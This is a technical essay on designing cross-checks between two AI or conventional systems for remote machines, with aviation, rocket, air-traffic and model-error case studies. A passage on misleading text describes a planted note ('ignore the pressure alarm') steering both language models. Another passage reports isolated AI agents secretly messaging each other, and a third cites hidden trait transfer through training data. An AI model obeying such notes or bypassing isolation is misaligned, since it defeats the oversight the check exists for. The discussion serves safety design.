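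Remote assistance for driverless vehicles works the other way round, with a person advising the machine. When a vehicle can't proceed, or its driving system is uncertain how to, it requests help from a remote assistant, and the driving system decides whether to follow the advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The driving system receives the person's suggestion and then evaluates it, so it is closer to a reviewer than to a second independent system.

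All seven companies in the Markey report claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo vehicle had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One incident doesn't show how often vehicles fail to reject bad advice, and the companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help.

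*Scenario 4* outlines a check that would use two AI models from different providers at a nuclear reactor. Both models would receive the same plant data, but the second would not see the first one's recommendation. A separate program would check both outputs against the plant's technical limits and procedures and block any statement that broke them. If the models disagreed, the operator would get both assessments, and the plant would take the conservative action until the operator decided. This design closely matches the definition of a two-system check, but *Scenario 4* reports no test of it.

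None of these accounts describes a deployed pair of AI systems that check each other in remote operation, though companies may use such pairs without publishing the details. The closest documented example is an older prototype by Fridman and colleagues, which compared two steering systems on a public road and alerted a person in the car rather than a remote operator.

### Labels, numbers and plans

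The simplest comparator for labels tests whether they are identical, which may be stricter than the task requires. When Fridman and colleagues compared the top labels of two image classifiers, the primary classifier's label was wrong in 62.4% of the disagreements. When they instead counted the primary as right if the correct label was among its top five, it was wrong in only 22.2% of the same disagreements, so many of the differences the comparator flagged did not matter by this looser standard.

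A remote machine's labels can be grouped by the action they require. If the inspection vehicle must avoid both ropes and cables, "rope" and "cable" should count as agreement. But grouping can also hide errors. Suppose a cable is in the way, and one system labels it "seaweed" while the other labels it "shadow". A strict comparator would alert the operator because the labels differ. If the designer has grouped seaweed and shadows as harmless, the comparator reports agreement and the vehicle moves toward the cable.

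Numbers need a tolerance, since two correct measurements are rarely identical. Perseverance's comparator originally had none. It compared checksums, which are short codes calculated from the result files, so any difference between the files caused a mismatch. In January 2025, two runs gave positions 1 mm apart, and the comparator rejected them. The method's typical error is 36 cm, so the difference had no practical importance.

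Nash and colleagues later found weak memory bits that caused such small differences. They excluded the known ones, but new ones kept appearing, so they also changed the comparator. It now accepts two runs if their uncertainty estimates differ by at most 10 cm and their positions are at most 10 cm apart, both on the map and in three dimensions. Memory faults typically shift each component of the position by less than 1 cm, well within the new tolerance.

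A tolerance should also reflect what the machine will do with the number. Suppose the vehicle may approach only if the nearest obstacle is at least 2 m from its path, and the systems estimate 2.1 m and 1.9 m. With a tolerance of 0.5 m the numbers agree, but the vehicle may approach under the first estimate and not under the second. If the estimates are 3 m and 8 m, the vehicle may approach under either, yet at least one system's estimate is badly wrong. The designer can require both the decisions and the numbers to match, but this will lead to more calls.

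The two numbers must also refer to the same moment. At 0.5 m/s, the vehicle moves 1.5 m in 3 s, so two correct distances to an obstacle ahead can differ by that much if one is 3 s older. Each output therefore needs a timestamp showing when the sensor took the data. Comparing outputs over a time window reduces calls caused by brief noise, but it delays the alarm and can average out a short, serious error. The comparator should add up the absolute differences so that an error to the left doesn't cancel one to the right.

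Perseverance runs the program again after a failure instead of waiting for help from Earth. On 2 February, the first run failed because one image had a checksum error, and the next two runs gave identical answers. Retrying works well for random memory faults, but it can be dangerous with AI systems whose answers vary from run to run. Suppose the primary is wrong on a yes-or-no question, and the second system gives the same wrong answer on one try in ten. If the comparator allows up to five tries and stops at the first match, the chance that it accepts the wrong answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single try.

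Plans are harder to compare because two safe routes can pass an obstacle on opposite sides. The comparator can compare a few important features, such as the destination and the smallest clearance. Alternatively, before it receives anything from the primary, the second system can mark the areas that the vehicle must avoid. A simple program then tests whether the primary's route enters any of them. This keeps the second system independent and avoids disagreements between two good routes. The test can't detect a safe route to the wrong weld, so the comparator has to check the destination as well.

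### The steering experiment

Fridman and colleagues tested a comparator for numbers that change over time, using recordings from 16 Tesla cars. The recordings covered 420 hours of driving under Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and included 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. Autopilot was the primary system, and the second system was a neural network that calculated a steering angle from video of the road. The network had learned from periods when Autopilot was steering, so it partly imitated the system it was meant to check.

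The comparator worked in three steps:

1. It limited both steering angles to between −10° and 10° and divided them by 10, so that each lay between −1 and 1.
2. It took the difference between them in each of the 30 video frames in one second and added up the differences.
3. It flagged the second if the total exceeded a threshold.

The best threshold was 10. If one system consistently steers to the same side of the other, the total reaches 10 when they differ by an average of 3.3° over the second, or by 20° for a sixth of a second. The limits in the first step turn both 12° and 40° into 10°, so the comparison misses the difference between them.

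To measure accuracy, Fridman and colleagues defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. They drew test windows evenly from these periods and from the rest of the driving. At a threshold of 10, the error rates for missed disengagement periods and for false flags averaged 9.6%. They concluded that the comparator could predict with 90.4% accuracy whether a disengagement would follow within five seconds.

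Ordinary driving contains far fewer disengagement periods than this test. If the 6,500 periods don't overlap, they take up 39,000 seconds, or 2.6% of the 420 hours. Suppose that both error rates are 9.6%. Over all the recorded driving, the comparator would then give these results:

| | Seconds in disengagement periods | Other seconds | All seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35,300 | 141,400 | 176,700 |
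| Not flagged | 3,700 | 1,331,600 | 1,335,300 |
| Total | 39,000 | 1,473,000 | 1,512,000 |

Only about a fifth of the flagged seconds would precede or surround a disengagement, compared with nine tenths in the evenly sampled test. The comparator would flag about seven minutes of every hour. The false-flag rate would have to drop from 9.6% to 2.4% for half of the flagged seconds to fall in disengagement periods, assuming the comparator still caught the same share of those periods. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a comparator that never flagged anything would be right 97.4% of the time.

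The experiment measured how well disagreement predicts disengagements, which are an imperfect record of Autopilot's errors. Autopilot can steer badly without the driver taking over, and a driver can take over when nothing is wrong, for example to leave the motorway. So the comparator was not necessarily wrong in four fifths of its flags. The last second of each period also comes after the disengagement, when predicting it is no longer useful.

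The road prototype went from camera image to warning screen in less than 200 milliseconds. Fridman and colleagues report that it appeared to work reliably and helped warn the driver several times during an evening rush hour. They don't report how many false or missed warnings there were on that drive.

### Free text and graded disagreement

Two texts can mean the same thing without sharing many words, so it is usually best to require machine instructions in a fixed form, with separate fields for the action, the target and any limits. The comparator can then treat each field as a label or a number. If the output has to be free text, a third model can judge whether the two versions agree, but it can also make mistakes. For example, it may treat "open valve 3" and "open valve 8" as equivalent because nearly all the words match.

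Cross-model perplexity is the graded measure that Gorbett and Jana used to express how improbable the second model finds the first model's answer. For an answer with *T* tokens, which are words or parts of words,

cross-model perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)],

where *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *p* is the probability that the second model gives it, and the sum runs over all *T* tokens. The result is 1 if the second model was certain of every token, and it rises as the answer becomes less probable. In one example, a model answered "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model gave that year a low probability, so the perplexity was high.

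On AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the measure averaged 0.73 across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Cross-model perplexity did better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The second model doesn't have to write its own answer, which saves computing time and may matter on a small computer aboard a vehicle.

Perplexity can be much less accurate than a comparison of finished answers. For pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate than the first, the two methods scored nearly the same on MMLU (0.75 for perplexity, 0.76 for comparison), but perplexity scored far lower on school arithmetic (0.62, against 0.90 for comparison). If both models can produce a short answer and there is time to compare them, direct comparison is the better choice.

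The difference may arise partly because the formula averages over the whole answer. If the second model gives each word of a three-word answer a probability of 0.9, counting one token per word, the perplexity is 1.11. Changing one probability to 0.01 raises it to 4.98. In a 30-word answer, the same change raises it only to 1.29, so one wrong number in a long report may go unnoticed. But when Gorbett and Jana used the measure to decide which questions to pass to the second model, scoring only the final number did slightly worse than scoring the full solution, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation.

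The measure also depends on wording, so the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer that it would have phrased differently. Each word's probability depends on the words before it, so an answer that starts from a false premise can look increasingly probable as it follows from that premise. The second model also takes the primary's answer as input, so this is not strictly a two-system check.

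A graded measure still needs a threshold before it can trigger a call. A perplexity of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk, and the right threshold depends on the models, answer length and the task. The designer has to set it using cases from the job with known answers, and check both how many errors it misses and how many calls it triggers.

### Same answer, different reasons

Two systems can agree on an answer for different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to list the clinical concepts behind its answer. On average, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts had an overlap of only 0.088. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of different concepts across both lists, so it ranges from 0 for lists with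 nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of five concepts that share one score 1/9, or 0.11, so the models typically shared less than one concept in five.

Bolla and colleagues warn that models which agree on an answer but share little reasoning do not necessarily corroborate each other. They suggest that a more useful check would require agreement on both the answer and the reasoning. However, much of the difference between models may come from which reasons they happen to list and how they word them each time, so the low overlap doesn't show that they reason differently. When the same model answered the same question ten times, the average overlap between its lists of reasons was only about 0.03 to 0.14.

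The stated reasons were also a poor guide to what had affected the answers. When Bolla and colleagues removed a cited concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed only 23.3% of the time. The model may still have used the concept, since other clues in the question could have led to the same answer. But a comparator that matched lists of stated reasons would be comparing text whose connection to the decision is uncertain, and it would call the operator on almost every case.

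It can be a good sign when two systems reach the same decision for different reasons, because their evidence may be different. For example, one system may choose "proceed" because a camera shows open water, and the other because sonar returns no echo from the path. A rule that required matching reasons would reject some of the most useful agreements.

Observations are easier to compare than explanations. Each system could report the position of every obstacle it found, and the comparator could match the positions within a tolerance. Before a "proceed", each system could also report which parts of the path its sensor covered. If the path is 6 m long and both systems could examine only the first 2 m, their agreement does not show whether the remaining 4 m is clear. The vehicle should then hold or move only within those first 2 m.

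## How both systems come to share a fault

Two systems can fail together because some cases are hard for both. Many pairs also have connections that carry a single fault into both answers, and these connections may lie outside the AI models. The table lists six routes, each with an invented example from the inspection vehicle.

| What the systems share | How the fault reaches both | Example |
|---|---|---|
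| Input | Both work from the same wrong data | The camera image freezes on open water |
| Program | Both depend on the same faulty code | A sonar routine doubles every distance |
| Task description | Both follow the same wrong or unclear instruction | The instruction doesn't mention slack ropes |
| Origins | Both learned the same error | The primary's wrong labels trained the second system |
| Deception | One false signal or message misleads both | A false beacon shifts the vehicle's apparent position |
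| Each other's answers | One system copies the other's error | The second system reads the primary's log |

The aircraft, rocket and air traffic control systems in the cases below were conventional equipment and software, not AI. Investigators reconstructed those failures in enough detail to trace a fault from its source into both units.

### Same input

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Airbus A320 family measures the angle with three sensors, each with a small vane that turns in the airflow. When the measured angle gets too close to the angle at which the wings stall, the flight computers stop the pilot from raising the nose further and may lower it.

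On 5 November 2014, sensors 1 and 2 on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, froze about a minute apart during the climb from Bilbao. BFU (2015), the German air accident investigation bureau, set out the sequence in an interim report:

1. The frozen sensors gave the computers a constant angle of about 4.5°.
2. The angle at which the protection engages falls as the aircraft speeds up. By 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2°, just below the frozen reading.
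3. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at that moment, and the protection immediately lowered the nose.
4. The co-pilot pulled the control stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.
5. At 08:04:54, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3, the only one still working.

The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled the aircraft about 4,000 feet lower.

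The last step follows because the computers calculated the mean of the three sensor readings and rejected any reading too far from it. If two sensors read *a* and the third reads *b*, the mean is (2*a* + *b*)/3. The matching readings are each |*a* − *b*|/3 from the mean, and the third is twice as far, at 2|*a* − *b*|/3. The third therefore always reaches the limit first, even if it is the only correct reading.

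This rejection did not cause the dive, which had begun a minute earlier. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed the monitoring test, the computers used only those two for further calculations. The correct third reading could affect the monitoring but not the controls.

The rejection misled the technicians on the ground, who were helping the crew by text. A fault message on board named sensor 3, so they suggested switching off the unit that processed its data if necessary. The crew did so at 08:36, but nothing changed. At 08:52, after looking at the readings from all three sensors, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2 at 08:59, and the pilots no longer had to hold the stick back. The aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the ground at 08:11, so the evidence for the right diagnosis was available 41 minutes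 before the technicians suggested it.

Two frozen sensors had contributed to a fatal accident six years earlier. XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) traces the fault to a rinse three days before the flight, when workers hosed down the aircraft without protecting the sensors. The same rinse let water into two sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage, and the water froze during the cruise.

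The monitoring system did not warn the crew because the sensors had stopped almost together and at nearly the same angle, around 4°, which was normal for the cruise. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* quotes at length the findings of the official French investigation, BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010).

The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that the stall protection would engage. They did this at about 4,000 feet, although the Flight Safety Foundation says Airbus's manual set a minimum of roughly 10,000 feet. The true angle of attack rose while the two frozen readings stayed low, so the protection never engaged. Sensor 3 was still working and set off the stall warning. During the recovery the crew lost control, partly because the automatic trim had moved the tail to its full nose-up position and nobody moved it back.

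The same fault kept the protection from engaging on the 2008 flight, when the crew needed it, and engaged it on the 2014 flight, when nothing was wrong.

Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) describes the 2008 accident as one in which two failed sensors outvoted the good one. David and Sartorius claim more narrowly that the matching blockage disabled the protections while the third sensor could still trigger a warning. In both accounts, the agreement between two sensors concealed the fault.

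One comparison on flight 888T did reveal a problem. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, once from the angle of attack and once from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The estimates differed, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The second estimate was useful because it didn't depend on the frozen sensors.

A double sensor blockage on an A321 prompted a US Department of Transportation rule requiring airlines to replace certain sensors. Another of the department's rules required flight-computer software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

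Two AI systems that read the same camera are worse off than the A321's computers, which at least received one correct reading. If the inspection vehicle's image freezes on open water, both systems may correctly describe the image and output "proceed", and the comparator will report agreement. A separate program can check the data before either system gets it, for example by testing whether the image changes when the vehicle moves. This would catch a frozen image, but not a clear, moving picture from a camera that points the wrong way.

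### Same program

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board's report). The rocket carried two units that measured its position and motion, one active and one running as a backup. Both had the same hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

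Both units failed in a routine that produced useful results only before lift-off. The routine tried to convert a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold whole numbers only from −32,768 to 32,767. The number was too large, and the program had no protection against the resulting error. The backup stopped working first, and the active unit stopped one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer then read part of the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

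The backup could have covered for a broken component in the active unit but not for a programming error, because it ran the same program on nearly the same measurements. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists the corrective measures, which include reviewing how the rocket handles double failures and simulating real flight paths with the units' electronics.

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down both the primary and backup versions of the automatic flight plan processing system at NATS, the UK air traffic company. The plan included two waypoints that were far apart but had the same name, and the software couldn't work out which part of the route crossed UK airspace. The primary system shut itself down rather than pass on unreliable data. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Staff then had to process flight plans by hand, which caused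 widespread delays and cancellations.

In both cases the second unit was a spare, and nothing compared its answers with those of the first. A two-system check can still have the same problem if neither system produces an answer. A comparator that tests only whether two outputs are identical would count two copies of the same error message as agreement. It should first check that each output is a valid answer, and the machine should go into a safe hold if either is not.

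Two different AI models may also depend on the same ordinary software routine. Suppose both of the inspection vehicle's systems get their distances from one sonar routine, and an error in it doubles every value. An obstacle 1.5 m away then appears to be 3 m away. If the vehicle needs 2 m of clearance, both models can reason correctly and still output "proceed". A diagram of only the two models would not show the shared routine, so a designer has to trace each system's data back to the sensor.

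### Same task description

Separate teams usually work from the same description of the job. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, that description was a specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 27 programmers were students at two universities who worked without communicating (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Each program had to pass 200 tests before the million-case trial, but the programs still did not fail independently. A few types of fault accounted for most of the joint failures, and the most prominent came from particular geometric calculations.

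Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program from the original specification. The 200 tests were passed by 48 programs, which the researchers then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

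Two or more programs failed on 429 of the same inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

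The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two. The circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake outputs that they don't.

The specification is clear there, so the mistake seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity elsewhere, in a condition about angles. A program can measure the angle either inside or outside a corner. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rounding rule makes their results differ in very close cases. Programs that used a different method from the reference program counted as wrong, even though the specification arguably allowed both.

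The published totals fit a single group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. There are 17,296 ways to choose three of the 48 programs, and 5,406 of these triples include at least two of the 18. If each of those triples fails on 419 inputs and the rest almost never fail, the average is

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 131 failures.

That is also the average Ron and colleagues report for triples that take a majority vote.

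| | Single programs | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting therefore helped despite the shared mistake. But the fall in the average overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures. Voting was most useful against a program that poor, because two better programs could outvote it.

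If the primary is one of the 18 programs, a second program picked at random from the other 47 has a 17 in 47 chance (36%) of belonging to the same group. It would then also fail on all 419 inputs, and if its wrong outputs matched the primary's, nobody would get a call. A program from outside the group would disagree with the primary on those inputs, but two programs can't settle a disagreement by vote, so a person would have to work out which answer was right. With two programs from outside the group alongside the primary, a vote would settle each of those cases without a call.

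Using a different agent system did not reliably avoid the shared mistake. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 from the same system. Ron and colleagues note that the models share training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the specification from the effect of that shared data. But the 1986 programmers had no language model in common and also made coincident errors in geometry, which suggests that the task itself was at least part of the cause. The results come from one specification and one program per configuration, so the size of the effect may be quite different on other tasks.

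In a remote operation, both systems usually receive the same instruction. Suppose a work order for the inspection vehicle gives weld 14 when the inspector meant weld 41. Both systems plan a route to weld 14, and the comparator reports agreement. An unclear instruction can have the same effect. If the instruction is to hold when "something blocks the way", both systems may decide that a slack rope beside the path doesn't count, although the current could carry it across. Having two people write the instructions separately could expose unclear wording, but it wouldn't help if both relied on the same faulty work order.

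### Same origins

An AI system's behaviour depends heavily on the examples it learned from. If two systems learned from the same mislabelled pictures, both may repeat the labelling errors even if their designs differ. Liu found correlated errors even between models from different families, but the figures don't show how much of the correlation came from shared data and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

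The connection is closer when one system learns from the other's outputs. Suppose the inspection vehicle's primary system labels 50,000 old photographs, and a supplier uses those labels to train the second system. The primary system labels pictures of thin cables against a dark background as "clear". During training, the second system gets a better score each time it matches a label, so it learns to call those pictures clear too.

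Further training makes such a second system imitate the primary more closely, but doesn't necessarily make it better at judging the water. If it copied the primary perfectly, it would never disagree with it. Otherwise, it would disagree mostly where it had failed to copy the primary, and because the primary is usually right, most of those disagreements would be false alarms.

Removing the visibly wrong labels may not be enough to prevent a shared fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers with no apparent connection to owls. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, but generally not otherwise.

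The experiment measured whether a liking for owls passed between models, not whether two models would make the same errors on a practical task, such as overlooking a cable. But it does show that inspecting the training examples cannot rule out a transfer between closely related models. A buyer who learns that a supplier trained the second system on outputs from the primary, or from another version of the primary, has reason to doubt that the two systems are independent, even if the examples look harmless.

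### Same deception

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals. A stronger false signal can make it calculate a plausible but wrong position, which is called spoofing. Suppose two AI systems guide an unmanned boat along a channel, and a false signal moves its apparent position 200 m to the west. Both systems steer east to get back on course, which sends the boat toward the rocks, and the comparator detects no disagreement between them.

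A second receiver of the same kind may not help, because the false signal can reach both. A depth sounder gives a different kind of evidence. If the chart shows 30 m of water at the apparent position and the sounder measures 8 m, the position, the chart or the sounder is wrong. The weight comparison on flight 888T also tested a reading against a quantity measured in another way.

Misleading text can lead two language models to make the same error, because they receive both their instructions and their working material as text and can confuse the two. For example, a note in the maintenance file at an unattended pumping station might read "ignore the pressure alarm on pump 3". If both systems read the file, both may output "keep running" when the alarm goes off. The note needn't be malicious. It might be left over from a repair last year, when the alarm was faulty.

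Estimates based on ordinary cases are also weak evidence of how the pair will perform under attack. The inspection vehicle's miss rates, for instance, describe hazards that turn up by chance, whereas an attacker can look for cases that fool both systems and present only those.

### Lost separation

Keeping the primary's answer from the second system is harder in a working installation than in a design diagram. Both systems may write to the same log or search the same store of past reports. If the primary records "approach to weld 12 clear" before the second system has answered, the second system may treat the entry as evidence. The vehicle's movement can also reveal the answer, because a vehicle that has begun its approach has evidently received a "proceed".

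In the earlier example, suppose the second system copies the primary's answer in a random half of cases and answers the rest separately, with independent errors.

| | Fully separate | Copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that both systems miss | 4 | 12 |
| Chance of a hazard after two "proceed" outputs | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Calls to the operator | 420 | 210 |

The number of calls halves because the systems can disagree only when the second one answers independently, so the drop does not show that they have improved.

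METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had messaged each other. Designers should therefore check what each system can read and write, including any files or services both can reach, rather than rely on telling them to work alone.

Maintenance can also make the two systems less independent, because AI systems often change after installation. Suppose engineers retrain the second system on every disagreement that the operator settled in the primary's favour. This should reduce false alarms, since the primary was right in most of those cases. But the operator will have approved some wrong answers, perhaps because the image was too coarse to show a cable. The second system then learns to treat those answers as correct, and it may not alert the operator the next time a similar cable hangs across the path.

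## Choosing a second system that fails differently

A second system is useful when it gets right the cases that the primary gets wrong. Buyers rarely know those cases in advance, so they usually choose based on how the two systems differ in provider, training data, sensors or method. The second system can also be a check that isn't a learned model, such as a simulation or a fixed limit.

### What each kind of difference costs

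| Second system | Faults it can avoid | What it may still share with the primary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model from another provider | Defects in one provider's software or updates | Sensors, training material | A second contract and a second set of updates |
| Model trained on other examples | Errors in the primary's training labels | Sensors, hard cases | Collecting and labelling the examples |
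| Model that uses another sensor | A blocked, frozen or badly aimed sensor | Task description, power supply | Equipment, weight and more false alarms |
| Another method on the same data | Weaknesses of one type of model | The data | Development, and perhaps lower accuracy |
| Physical simulation | Plans that the machine can't carry out safely | A wrong map or wrong readings | Building the simulation and keeping it up to date |
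| Fixed limits | Readings or commands outside a safe range | Wrong readings within the range | Holds when nothing is wrong |
| Small verified program | Programming errors in the check itself | Wrong readings, a badly chosen rule | Specialists to specify and prove it |

Changing the provider is often the cheapest option because it needs no new equipment, but it may also make the least difference to how the second system fails. New training examples cost more and can still repeat old errors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that learned systems need so many examples that another AI system often labels them. A buyer should ask who or what labelled each system's examples.

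Choosing a second system that uses a different method may help less than it seems to. The image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16, for instance, tended to fail on the same images despite their different designs.

A separate sensor gives the second system evidence that the primary doesn't have, but it also creates more opportunities for the two systems to disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that designers can manage two separate pictures of a scene without false alarms. The second picture can be simpler, though. A self-driving car's primary system has to tell a bicycle from a pedestrian to predict how each will move, while a safety system could put a cautious margin around every object without identifying it. Likewise, a sonar system on the inspection vehicle wouldn't have to distinguish a cable from a fish.

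Fixed limits suit questions that a simple measurement can answer. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is a drone that is safe while it stays inside a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance program can override the AI at the boundary. Sometimes the operator can change the job to make a simple check possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

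Simulation is a good way to check plans. It can test whether a route would drain the battery or let the current push the vehicle into the platform, and the test doesn't depend on how the AI chose the route. Engineers used a simulation to check the AI-planned drives on Mars. But a simulation contains only the obstacles that someone has put into it, so it would miss a cable that came loose last night.

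### Different providers, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of different language models overlap. They used three sets of answers:

- 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models;
- 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a set of model evaluations run by Stanford University;
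- 20 models that each rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, or 1,800 combinations.

For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two wrong answers were the same. The average was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with about 13% and 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. (The chance rates differ because most Hugging Face questions had ten options and the Helm questions had four.) Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

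Random picking is a low baseline for how often two systems give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two people who had never met would also match more often than chance. The reason for the match makes no difference to an operator, because the comparator can't detect an error when both answers are wrong in the same way.

The match rates also don't show how often both models were wrong. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They then agree on a wrong answer for 3% of all questions and disagree on the other 2%, which leads to a call.

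Models from different companies can behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who paired them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from the cross-check.

### What goes with shared errors

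Kim and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay fixed. The first row of the table gives the estimate for two models of average accuracy from different companies and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures (the base designs on which developers build their models). The other rows show how much each feature adds to that estimate. A standard deviation measures how widely the models' accuracies spread around the average.

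| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pair | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not tested | not tested |
| One model a standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| The other model a standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Extra when both are | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |

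The first two columns give the share of joint errors that match. The résumé column gives the correlation between two models' errors, measured as the difference between each model's rating and a person's. People rated only 450 of the 1,800 combinations, and such ratings are partly subjective.

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the company. Two models from different companies, each a standard deviation more accurate than average, would match on

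0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737,

or 74% of the questions that both got wrong. Two average models from the same company would match on only 62%. On Hugging Face it was the other way round. Sharing both a company and an architecture raised the estimate from 40% to 54%, while the same gain in accuracy for both models raised it only to 45%. Models of similar size also shared more errors there.

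The regression accounts for between a third and three fifths of the variation between pairs, so two pairs that have similar characteristics can still behave very differently. It also describes existing models, and can't prove that switching to another company or architecture would reduce shared errors.

Accurate models may share more errors partly because they already answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors fall mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, which would lead better models to pick them.

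### When the better system is less independent

These results mean the buyer faces a trade-off. A more accurate second system makes fewer errors, but when both systems are wrong, it is more likely to give the same wrong answer as the primary.

The Helm estimates give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the primary is one standard deviation more accurate than average, replacing an average second model with one as accurate as the primary raises the expected match rate from 66% to 74%. The stronger model lets fewer errors through if it reduces the number of questions that both get wrong by more than 11%. That seems achievable, so on questions like these the stronger model may well be the better choice despite being less independent.

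A more accurate pair of models makes fewer errors, but the operator can expect a larger share of them to pass without a call. Kim and colleagues calculated how often two models agreed when at least one was wrong, meaning that both gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, they estimate 24% for an average pair from different companies and 32% when both models are a standard deviation more accurate.

In a hiring simulation from the same study, twenty employers each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If their rankings had been independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. With models picked at random for each employer, about 20% received none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a separate simulation, where each employer could hire one person, the employers were most likely to hire the best applicants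 when they used the newest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. A two-system check can gain more from variety than these employers could, because a disagreement brings in a person to review the case.

A buyer who uses the primary system to score candidates for the second would favour those that repeat its mistakes. Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers by treating its own as correct. It overrated models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked their shared errors as right.

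### Forecasts and legal questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models from three providers on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes", and the error was that estimate minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, and it stayed about as high after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

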